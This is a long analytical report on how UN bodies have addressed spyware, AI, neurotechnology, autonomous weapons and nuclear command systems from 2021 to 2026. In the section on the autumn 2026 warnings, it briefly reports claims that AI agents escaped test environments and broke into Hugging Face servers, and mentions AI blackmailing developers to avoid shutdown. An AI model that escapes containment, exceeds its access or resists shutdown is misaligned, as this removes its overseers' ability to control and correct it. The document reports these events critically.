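Other governments chose narrower measures. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37 in November 2021. The same month, the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist, which made it harder for American companies to supply it. In 2023 President Joe Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that endangered national security or that foreign governments had used to violate rights. Talks led by Britain and France produced a voluntary code of practice in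 April 2025 that allows for lawful government use of these tools.

The experts' appeals may have contributed to the American measures, but so did officials' suspicion that spyware had reached the phones of dozens of US government staff abroad. American policy also proved reversible when the US immigration agency revived a contract with Paragon, another spyware company, in 2025.

The High Commissioner addressed the abuse of spyware again in a September 2022 report, according to the Geneva Internet Platform, which tracks digital policy. The Human Rights Council covered the subject in an April 2025 resolution on protecting human rights defenders in the digital age. ARTICLE 19's *UN new resolution on human rights defenders* reports that Norway led the negotiations, more than 50 states co-sponsored the text, and the Council adopted it by consensus.

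The text was adopted by consensus, but agreement was hard to reach. Russia proposed three amendments with China's support, and some governments objected even to the term "human rights defenders", which the General Assembly had approved 26 years earlier. Forum Menschenrechte's *FMR Bericht zur 58. Tagung des UN MRR* (2025), an account by a network of German human rights groups, describes an unusually long series of negotiations. A government may let a text pass without a vote because it expects to lose, or because it thinks the text will have no consequences for it.

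### Bachelet's 2021 report on AI

The Council had asked the High Commissioner to study how AI affects privacy. In the resulting report, published in September 2021, Bachelet made three requests to states:

- ban AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law;
- suspend the sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk for human rights until adequate safeguards are in place;
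- suspend remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as live facial recognition, at least until the authorities can show that it meets privacy standards and has no significant problems of accuracy or discrimination.

The ban adds the least to states' existing obligations, although it sounds the toughest. States are already obliged not to use an application that no one can use without violating human rights law, and to protect people from companies that use it. OHCHR's two examples were government scoring of citizens' social behaviour and systems that sort people into groups on discriminatory grounds.

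The two moratoriums go further, because they would apply before anyone had proved a violation. They put the burden of proof on those who want to use the technology, much as the General Assembly did with driftnets in 1991. The request on biometric recognition is also precise enough for an outsider to check whether it is being followed, but the report does not define "high risk", so each government is left to decide which systems qualify.

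A hypothetical example illustrates Bachelet's concern about public spaces. If a camera system wrongly matches one face in a thousand to a police watch list, and 100,000 people pass through a railway station in a day, the system will flag about 100 of them by mistake. The report states more generally that small error rates can cause serious harm when AI is widely used. It adds that an AI prediction should not by itself give police reasonable suspicion of anyone.

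The Human Rights Council responded within weeks. On 7 October 2021 it adopted Resolution 48/4 on privacy, led by Brazil and Germany, according to APC, a network of internet rights groups. In the preamble, the Council welcomed the High Commissioner's work on privacy and noted her office's reports "with interest", a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a report without accepting its recommendations.

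No general moratorium on high-risk AI followed. The European Union came closest to what Bachelet had asked for. Its AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, prohibits social scoring and bars police from using live facial recognition in public except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. The similarities are poor evidence that the UN influenced the EU, because the European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, five months before the report, and Bachelet's office cited the proposal as an example of risk-based regulation.

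Elsewhere, governments have expanded their use of the technology. In August 2025 the British government announced ten more police vans with live facial recognition cameras. Britain can argue that its safeguards meet the conditions in the report, and no UN body has the power to settle whether they do.

### The Council's resolutions on new technologies

Since 2019 the Human Rights Council has adopted a resolution on new digital technologies every two years. South Korea leads the series with Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco and Singapore.

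| Resolution | Main development | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 41/11 (2019) | Began the series | A study by the Council's Advisory Committee |
| 47/23 (2021) | Turned to technology companies and technical standards | Consultations and reports by the High Commissioner |
| 53/29 (2023) | Gave AI much more attention | A survey of the UN's existing work, published in 2024 |
| 59/11 (2025) | Continued the series | A report on states' duties concerning AI, published in June 2026 |

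The 2023 negotiations moved "from diagnosis to a more substantive approach", according to Global Partners Digital (2023), a British organisation that took part. Even so, the most definite instructions in these resolutions go to UN staff and experts, because the Council can require its staff to write a report but can only encourage a government to change a law.

The reports still have some use. In its 2024 survey, reproduced in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 HRC Study Guide* (2025), the High Commissioner's office collected recommendations from across the UN's human rights bodies and identified gaps. The June 2026 report explains what human rights law requires of states at each stage in the life of an AI system. It treats human rights due diligence, meaning checks for possible harm before and during use, as the basis for the other requirements, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's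 *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. A lawyer challenging a government's AI system could use the June 2026 report as a guide to arguments, though not as a source of law.

The UN Human Rights Council adopted the 2025 resolution without a vote (*New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, 2025). Forty states sponsored the draft, most of them European. The sponsors did not include China or the United States, the two countries where most of the leading AI companies are based.

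The Council's independent experts continue to publish on narrower subjects. A UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025) report covers governments and companies that buy AI systems made by others. *Freedom of Expression in the Digital Sphere* (Dolgoff, 2026) summarises a report on AI and free expression that Irene Khan, Kaye's successor, presented in June 2026. But the UN's financial crisis has cut reporting and resources for about one in four of the experts' thematic posts, according to ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a joint statement by human rights groups. These cuts threaten the part of the work that the Council can order.

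### Neurotechnology and military technology

Neurotechnology means devices that read or alter the activity of the brain and nerves, such as implants that let paralysed people control a computer. The Council first addressed neurotechnology in October 2022, when it asked its Advisory Committee of 18 experts to study the subject (Resolution 51/3). The committee reported in 2024 that such devices could expose or change a person's thoughts without consent. In April 2025 the Council asked the committee to draft guidelines on applying existing human rights law to these devices.

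Some national law was already ahead of the UN. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered an American company, Emotiv, to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator through a headset.

In 2022, the Council also asked the Advisory Committee, in Resolution 51/22, to study the human rights effects of new military technologies. Governments have mostly discussed autonomous weapons in talks under a treaty on conventional weapons, so they have concentrated on humanitarian law, the rules for armed conflict. Human Rights Watch argues that these weapons also affect at least six obligations and principles of human rights law, including the right to life. Human rights law matters particularly outside war, because a police force that used an autonomous weapon against a crowd could not rely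 on the more permissive rules for armed conflict.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the current High Commissioner, told the Human Rights Council that he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He said that an AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off is too powerful. Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* connects this remark with reports in July that OpenAI's agents had escaped controlled environments and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software.

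Türk asked the countries that host AI companies or are part of the AI supply chain to agree on "red lines", with independent verification. He also said he would write to the companies. In a written statement a week later, he asked the companies to strengthen automated monitoring of their models and share lessons from safety incidents, according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*. His description of AI is the gravest by a UN human rights official, but it creates no legal duty. He can publish, persuade and embarrass, but a company that ignored his letter would break no UN rule.

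The Council adopted Resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights on 6 October, without a vote. Egypt and Bangladesh led the initiative, according to the Egyptian news report *مصر تقود مبادرة لاعتماد أول قرار بمجلس حقوق الإنسان حول الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Sada El-Balad), which stresses development, decent work and the transfer of technology to poorer countries. Thirteen states from four regions co-sponsored the resolution.

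*Towards a global AI human rights law?*, by the legal scholar Yuval Shany for the Institute for Ethics in AI, describes the text. The preamble covers harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy, poor working conditions and damage to the environment. These are much more familiar than the dangers Türk had described a month earlier. In the operative part, the Council affirms that international law applies to AI from design to use. It calls on states to consider human rights when regulating AI and to address its harmful effects.

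The Council also wants states to ban AI applications that fail to respect human rights and to keep humans in charge of decisions involving AI, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI*. Like Bachelet's first request in 2021, the call for a ban mostly repeats what states already owe under their treaties. It is only a recommendation for governments outside those treaties.

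Shany welcomes the resolution but says it falls short in several ways. The groups behind the ISHR statement approved of its attention to economic and social rights, the environment and the concentration of wealth from AI, but regretted that it dealt too weakly with AI surveillance and the freedoms of assembly and association. The wording on surveillance may be weak because the resolution needed consensus and many governments in the Council use these tools themselves.

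The Council plans a debate in June 2027, and the High Commissioner's office is to report within a year. The day before it adopted the AI resolution, the Council approved by consensus a Chinese-proposed resolution on accessibility for people with disabilities and others. In that resolution, the Council describes AI partly as an opportunity and asks states to combine innovation with safety, according to Global Times' *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026).

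### General Comment 36 on autonomous weapons

The Human Rights Committee, which is separate from the Human Rights Council, has 18 independent experts who monitor how states carry out the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It publishes its interpretations of the Covenant as general comments. General Comment 36, from October 2018, concerns the right to life in Article 6. It replaced two comments from the 1980s, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018).

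In paragraph 65, the UN Human Rights Committee says that states developing, buying, selling or using weapons "must always consider their impact on the right to life". It says autonomous weapon systems "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions, including who is legally responsible for their use. It concludes that states should not develop such systems and put them into operation, in war or peace, unless there is proof that using them would comply with Article 6 and other applicable international law.

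Under this restriction, a state may go ahead once someone has established that the weapon can comply, but the Committee does not say who must establish it or how, so a government could assign the task to its own defence ministry. Many states already conduct such reviews, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful.

Two other phrases are ambiguous. "Lacking in human compassion and judgment" might describe every autonomous weapon, since no machine feels compassion, or only those that operate without adequate human control. "Developed and put into operation" might restrict development by itself, or only development that leads to use. The reference to "development" in the preceding sentence supports the stricter reading, but a government could defend the looser one.

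The Committee uses "must" for the duty to consider the right to life and "should not" for the restriction on autonomous weapons, which it presents as its "view". The duty is plainly an interpretation of the treaty, while the restriction is closer to advice. The advice still follows from the duty, because a state that fielded a weapon without knowing whether it could tell a soldier from a child would risk killing people arbitrarily, which Article 6 forbids.

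Paragraph 66, on weapons of mass destruction, is much harsher. The Committee declares that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is incompatible with respect for the right to life and may be a crime under international law. The Committee went further in 1984, when it said that states should prohibit the production, testing and possession of nuclear weapons and recognise these acts as crimes against humanity. The UN Human Rights Committee's records show that a member, Mr Bouzid, reminded colleagues of the earlier text during the drafting in July 2016. Shany, who later analysed the Council's AI resolution, was responsible for the draft.

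Language from a general comment can also spread to other bodies. To explain a duty under Article 6, the Committee said in paragraph 62 that climate change and environmental damage were "some of the most pressing and serious threats" to the right to life. When the Human Rights Council recognised a right to a healthy environment in 2021, it used nearly the same words, but in the preamble to a recommendation.

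### Why a general comment carries more weight

A Council resolution sets out what governments would like other states to do, while a general comment is a monitoring body's interpretation of what the parties to a treaty have already agreed to do. The parties chose that body, but the treaty does not make its comments binding. A government that disregards one still risks a court later agreeing with the Committee.

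In its November 2010 judgment in the case of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, the International Court of Justice explained how much weight these interpretations deserve. Diallo, a Guinean businessman, had lived in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo for 32 years when the authorities there detained and expelled him in 1996. Guinea sued, and the Court found that the Congo had violated the Covenant's rules on detention and expulsion. It noted that the Committee's decisions supported the Court's reading of those rules.

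In paragraph 66 of that judgment, the Court said it was not obliged to follow the Committee but should "ascribe great weight" to its interpretation. It reasoned that states had created this independent body specifically to supervise the treaty, and that consistent interpretation lets individuals and governments know what the law requires. Neither reason applies to Human Rights Council resolutions, because governments with their own interests adopt them and are usually not interpreting a particular treaty.

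The Court can give a committee's interpretation "great weight" and still reject it. In a 2021 case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the Court applied the usual rules of interpretation and disagreed with another committee's view that a treaty against racial discrimination also covered some distinctions based on nationality.

Governments respond to draft general comments partly to prevent the final text from being used against them. The United States thanked the Committee in its *Observations of the United States of America* (2014) on a draft about detention, and promised to carry out its obligations "under the Covenant". That promise covers the treaty but not the Committee's reading of it. The United States has long maintained that general comments deserve consideration but do not create law.

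The American government also argues that the Covenant does not apply to its actions abroad, and that in armed conflict the more specific humanitarian law takes priority. If it is right, paragraph 65 would have little effect on most American military uses of autonomous weapons. The Committee disagrees on both points. It says that the Covenant and humanitarian law complement each other in war, and that the right to life protects people abroad whom a state's military activities affect directly and foreseeably. The International Court of Justice agrees that the Covenant can apply abroad and in wartime, but held in 1996 that humanitarian law determines which killings in war are arbitrary. On that approach, an autonomous weapon that complied with humanitarian law would usually comply with Article 6 too.

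The Committee's reach also depends on which treaties a state has joined. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, so the treaty that General Comment 36 interprets does not bind China. Individuals can complain to the Committee only against states that have accepted a separate protocol, and Britain, India, Israel and the United States have not. For those four, the Committee's main tool is to review their reports periodically and make recommendations.

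General Comment 36 has not stopped states from developing autonomous weapons. It is probably most useful in court after someone has been killed, where a government that had not carried out a proper review would struggle to show that it had taken the right to life seriously.

### UNESCO's recommendations and the duty to report

*A Role for the Human Rights Council*, from Luxembourg's Permanent Mission in Geneva, notes that 193 states adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by acclamation in November 2021. The Recommendation advises against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Two months before its adoption, Bachelet's office had cited a draft of this passage to support a ban on social scoring. China joined the acclamation despite its extensive surveillance systems, and doing so did not commit it to dismantling any of them.

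UNESCO member states adopted a second recommendation, on neurotechnology, in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in November 2025. UN News gives the date as 5 November and Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* gives it as 12 November, but both describe the text as non-binding. It addresses governments, companies and research organisations, and covers devices from design to disposal. Smedley (2025) writes that it "entered into force" on 12 November, a phrase often used of treaties, but its contents did not become law.

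The binding duties come from UNESCO's constitution, a treaty that every member has accepted. Under Article IV, each state must submit each new recommendation to its "competent authorities", usually the parliament or the ministries concerned, within one year of the end of the session that adopted it. For the neurotechnology recommendation, the deadline was mid-November 2026. Under Article VIII, states must also report to UNESCO on the action they have taken, generally every four years.

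These duties are only procedural. A government would comply if its health ministry considered the neurotechnology recommendation and rejected every line, provided the government reported this honestly, but it would be in breach if it adopted strict protections for brain data and never sent a report. UNESCO has no real penalty for late or missing reports, so the duty is useful mainly because it makes officials look at the text and gives campaigners a date on which to ask what their government has done.

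The duty also ends when a state leaves UNESCO. The United States was not a member when UNESCO adopted the AI recommendation. It rejoined in 2023, and gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

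## AI in the General Assembly: autonomous weapons, nuclear command and civilian systems

Between 2023 and 2026 the General Assembly dealt with AI on three tracks. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons listed dangers such as an arms race and asked for talks. In 2025 it "demanded" that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, although six nuclear-armed states voted no. On civilian AI, it set up without a vote a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments, but by November 2026 members were openly divided. The Assembly has generally described AI as a source of risks and has not called it a threat. None of these texts obliges a government to limit what it or its companies build.

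Much of the Assembly's work happens in committees that include every UN member. The First Committee handles disarmament and the Second handles economic development. A draft that a committee approves goes to the full Assembly, usually in December, so members vote on most of these texts twice, and the totals differ slightly.

### Four years of votes on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Not all of these weapons use AI. With a remotely operated drone, a person may still make every decision to fire. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, as does the right to life, which the Human Rights Committee discussed in General Comment 36. Governments disagree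 about whether to add rules specific to these weapons.

Austria put forward the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 with 42 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The Assembly has taken up the subject every year since.

| Text | For, against, abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241 (December 2023) | 152, 4, 11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
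| Resolution 79/62 (December 2024) | 166, 3, 15 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| Resolution 80/57 (December 2025) | 164, 6, 7 | That talks in Geneva complete the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| First Committee draft (October 2026) | 163 in favour | Negotiation of an instrument |

The totals are not fully comparable, because the number of delegations in the room varies. In 2023 the draft got 164 votes in committee, twelve more than in the full Assembly the following month. The 2026 figure is also from a committee vote, on 29 October (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). It is best compared with the committee vote of November 2025, which was 156 in favour and 5 against (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Between those two votes, support grew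 by seven, even though the request had become bolder.

The opposition changed more than the majority did. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against the 2023 resolution. By December 2025, the opponents were Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China abstained, and India neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. The United States had voted for the first two resolutions, but according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), it fought hard to keep a mandate for treaty negotiations out of the second.

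The Assembly's list of risks from autonomous weapons grew after the first year. In 2024 it named an emerging arms race, worse conflicts and humanitarian crises, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation, and the spread of the weapons to "unauthorised recipients and non-State actors". It described these as effects on global security and on regional and international stability. In 2025 it listed much the same risks but described them as effects on "international peace and security", the phrase the Charter uses for the Security Council's work.

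That change moved the text closer to the language of Article 39, but the Assembly still expressed concern only about what autonomous weapons might lead to and did not say that they threaten the peace. Firmer wording would have had little legal effect. The Assembly could, however, instruct UN staff, and the Secretary-General's report followed in August 2024. It drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and another 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups.

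Under the World Court's 1996 test, majorities of this size are weak evidence that a customary ban is forming, because the Assembly was asking for new rules rather than stating an existing one. In Resolution 80/57, the Assembly noted that the Secretary-General wanted a binding instrument with a "two-tier approach", which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Governments would have less need to negotiate a prohibition if they believed that the law already banned the first group outright.

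### The talks in Geneva

The Assembly addressed its 2025 request to the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention is a framework, and its rules on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons are in five protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They still managed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had begun to use them. But autonomous weapons matter far more to the major military powers than blinding lasers did, and more than ten years of talks on them had not produced a protocol.

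States made some progress before the review conference of November 2026. According to Reaching Critical Will, Brazil told the convention's expert group in 2025, on behalf of 42 states, that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft text. These states included France and Germany, which both have large arms industries. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the group agreed by consensus in September 2026 on elements for a possible instrument, and that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, called this an important step. The group thus did what the Assembly had asked, though it would probably have tried to do so anyway because its own mandate already required it. It did not settle whether the instrument should be binding.

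Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the review conference to settle that point. Under their joint proposal, an expert group would have negotiated a new protocol over 25 days in 2027 and submitted a draft the same year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The seven states left specific prohibitions to the negotiators. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

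Most states at the conference supported a binding protocol. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 did, and that arms-producing countries including Russia, the United States and Israel opposed it. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The meeting ended past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, after a night of argument over a few words.

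The most detailed account of that night comes from Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave up one phrase after another. The main versions were:

- negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand;
- an ordinary "protocol";
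- an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol";
- an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements", and no presumption;
- a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions";
- a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The first two would have committed the parties to working on a binding text, because binding rules under this convention take the form of protocols. An "instrument" could be a protocol, a declaration or a code of conduct. The majority had therefore already conceded the main legal point by about two in the morning. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed in the next hour and a half.

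Other reports support the outline of Løvold's account, though Løvold has an interest in blaming Russia and the United States. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Of the three main opponents, only Russia was still objecting at the end, and delegates heard that its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States had worked with Russia to weaken the experts' report in September and opposed binding rules, but it seems to have been willing to let Russia do most of the blocking. Israel had voted against the Assembly's resolution the year before and took the same side in Geneva.

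Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that the CCW is the right forum. The second argument is much weaker if Russia will not negotiate there. Russia could have avoided any new legal duty by not joining a protocol, so its concern was more likely that a protocol would set a standard by which others could judge its weapons. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, Russia and other leading developers, including the United States, want more freedom to build autonomous weapons.

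### What the two-year mandate allows

According to Anews, the decision of 21 November requires the expert group to develop an instrument by 2028 and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The parties would then decide, again by consensus, so a government that opposes binding rules has two chances to block them, first in the group and then among the parties.

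Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the way to a binding instrument was "still open". She has a point, since the group previously had to formulate elements of an instrument and now has to write the instrument itself. But Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the parties have only agreed to decide later whether to aim for one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and urged states to act on the call that 163 of them had supported in the First Committee three weeks earlier.

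Those 163 states could pursue a treaty outside the CCW. The Arms Control Association has noted that supporters of a treaty turned to the Assembly because it decides by majority vote. The Assembly can convene a negotiating conference without the consent of the major powers, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Groups of governments frustrated with the CCW's progress also negotiated treaties outside it, against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

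The states with the most weapons may stay out of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons. Israel, Russia and the United States have not joined the mine treaty or the cluster munitions treaty. A new treaty could still affect them indirectly by making it harder to buy parts, export weapons or operate with allies that had joined, but it would not stop them from building the weapons for themselves.

The talks are still under way, but campaigners say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts on a limited scale. Outsiders often cannot check this, because a drone that chooses its own target may look just like one under remote control. The same problem would make a ban hard to verify.

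### The demand for human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces rely on command, control and communications systems to detect attacks, inform leaders and transmit their orders. AI could help officers sort satellite and radar data more quickly, but it could also give them a false warning that they trust too much when there are only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Older technology has also produced false warnings. In 1983 a Soviet system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false.

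In December 2025 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the use of AI in nuclear command systems. It demanded that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*).

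"Demands" is about as strong a verb as the Assembly can use, and it shows how seriously the majority takes a matter. But a demand about members' weapons is still a recommendation, with the same legal effect as "calls upon". Lawyers can argue about whether a Security Council "demand" is binding, as they did over the COVID-19 ceasefire, but the Assembly has no power to bind members on their weapons. In March 2022 the Assembly demanded, by 141 votes to 5, that Russia stop using force against Ukraine and withdraw its troops, but Russia did neither.

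The demand also leaves room for AI in nuclear command systems, since it calls only for humans to keep control of systems that "integrate" AI. Governments could accept that wording and still build quite different systems, because they may disagree about what counts as control. A president who orders a launch based on a machine's assessment has control in one sense, but the machine has in effect already made the important judgment, particularly if nobody has time to check it.

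Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted no: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan did not. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted no. The result was close to the earlier committee vote, which approved the draft by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

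Britain, France and the United States voted against a principle quite close to their own policy. In 2022 they jointly promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control that decision. The three governments may have objected to taking instructions about their arsenals from the Assembly, or to the passage tying the demand to nuclear disarmament. The six votes against should therefore not be read as support for letting machines launch nuclear weapons.

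Under the 1996 test, the resolution is poor evidence of a customary rule, because most of the states whose conduct it concerns opposed it and 44 others abstained. The nuclear powers' public statements may be a stronger basis for an obligation. The World Court held in 1974 that France had bound itself by publicly announcing that it would end nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But a statement binds a government only if the government intends to be bound, and the statements of 2022 and 2024 read more like descriptions of policy. Even so, a government that has described human control as its policy would be embarrassed to abandon it openly.

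The resolution's title refers to "possible risks", which is oddly tentative for a text that makes a demand. The word "possible" helped keep the text from implying that any state's existing systems were dangerous, but it did not win over the states that own most of those systems.

On the same day the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no. Britain and France, which had opposed the nuclear text, did not oppose this one. It required much less of them, since the Assembly decided only to hold informal exchanges in Geneva about the opportunities and challenges of military AI. The United States had voted for an earlier version in 2024, and its reversal a year later was due more to the change of government in Washington than to any change in the text.

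### Civilian AI: from consensus to a panel

The Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI leave out military uses, and the first two were mainly about helping countries benefit from the technology. The United States led Resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024.

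In the resolution, the Assembly called on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law, or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. This request would matter a good deal if governments followed it. The first part resembles Michelle Bachelet's 2021 request for a ban and, like it, adds little to existing duties. The second part goes further, but the Assembly did not define "undue" or create a body to decide which systems pose such risks.

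The preamble is equally mild about the dangers. The Assembly recognised that improper or malicious design and use of AI could pose risks, such as slowing development, widening the gap between rich and poor countries or undermining human rights. It did not describe AI itself as a threat, or mention the danger the UN's human rights chief raised in 2026 of an AI system escaping its developers' control. That danger does not fit the weapons resolutions either, since the system need not be a weapon.

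China followed in July 2024 with a resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) says that 140 countries supported it. The American and Chinese texts were compatible, and each government supported the other's.

In September 2024 members agreed to go further in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital policy. They carried out part of it in August 2025, when the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote and created two bodies:

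- The **Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. It reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and produces a summary report each year.
- The **Global Dialogue on AI Governance** is a yearly meeting at which governments and others discuss the panel's findings and compare policies. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

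Member states limited both bodies from the start. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may explain the evidence on a danger but may not tell governments how to respond. The Dialogue can produce summaries and shared understandings, neither of which is binding. If the panel wrote that advanced AI threatened humanity, that would be a scientific finding with no legal force of its own.

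A UN panel's finding about AI might still matter later, even though the panel cannot give orders. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has no such power either, but in 2025 the International Court of Justice treated its reports as the best available science when it determined what states must do to prevent climate harm. A government accused of ignoring a danger from AI would find it harder to claim it did not know if a UN panel had described the danger in a report that every member state had received. For this to happen, the panel would have to be specific and governments would have to accept it as impartial.

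### The American vote against the panel

The panel's impartiality was questioned before it started work. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the Associated Press. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did China and Russia.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that the United States would not give authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also objected that the process for choosing the panel's members was not transparent.

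The legal part of this objection is weak. Article 22 of the Charter lets the Assembly create the bodies it needs, and a panel that can only summarise research cannot dictate anything. The concern about influence is more reasonable, because governments do argue over who sits on expert bodies. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. But the UN said it chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN offices and agencies. The panel includes two American and two Chinese experts, too few for either country's experts to control it.

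American opposition matters more in practice than in law, because many of the companies that build the most capable models are American and the panel cannot compel them to share information. If the US government discouraged cooperation, the panel would have to rely on published research and whatever companies chose to disclose.

### The divided vote of November 2026

Assembly members were far more divided over the next text on the panel and the Dialogue, a Russian draft on supporting their work. The Second Committee approved it on 24 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Russian reports give 42 abstentions. Fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for the draft.

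Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea sponsored the draft with Russia. Brazil, China and India were among those in favour, according to the Russian site 72news.ru (2026). The draft has 13 paragraphs and would affirm the UN's central role in international discussion of civilian AI. It also states that human rights must be respected throughout the life of an AI system, much as Resolution 78/265 did.

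Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented AI as a "technology for all" and a force for good. He said Western governments had objected to wider access for developing countries and to language against a few companies and states monopolising AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). His account treats concentrated ownership of AI as the danger, rather than what AI might do.

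The opponents gave other reasons. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before members had discussed the substance there. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Britain said the vote proved there was no consensus. Russia denied that the draft would duplicate existing work.

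Chumakov may be partly right, since governments can use procedural objections to avoid saying that they dislike the content. But the European governments' record suggests that they were not simply trying to obstruct UN work on AI. They had let the Assembly create the panel without a vote in 2025, and in February they had supported its members despite American objections. The United States, by contrast, complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, and it had opposed the panel itself nine months earlier. The 57 votes against therefore do not all represent support for the American view that the UN should stay out of AI governance.

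Some other states had practical worries. Mexico voted for the draft but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in making AI and setting its rules. Zambia, which abstained, pointed out that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. The full Assembly was due to vote on the draft in December.

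## AI in the Security Council, 2023 to 2026

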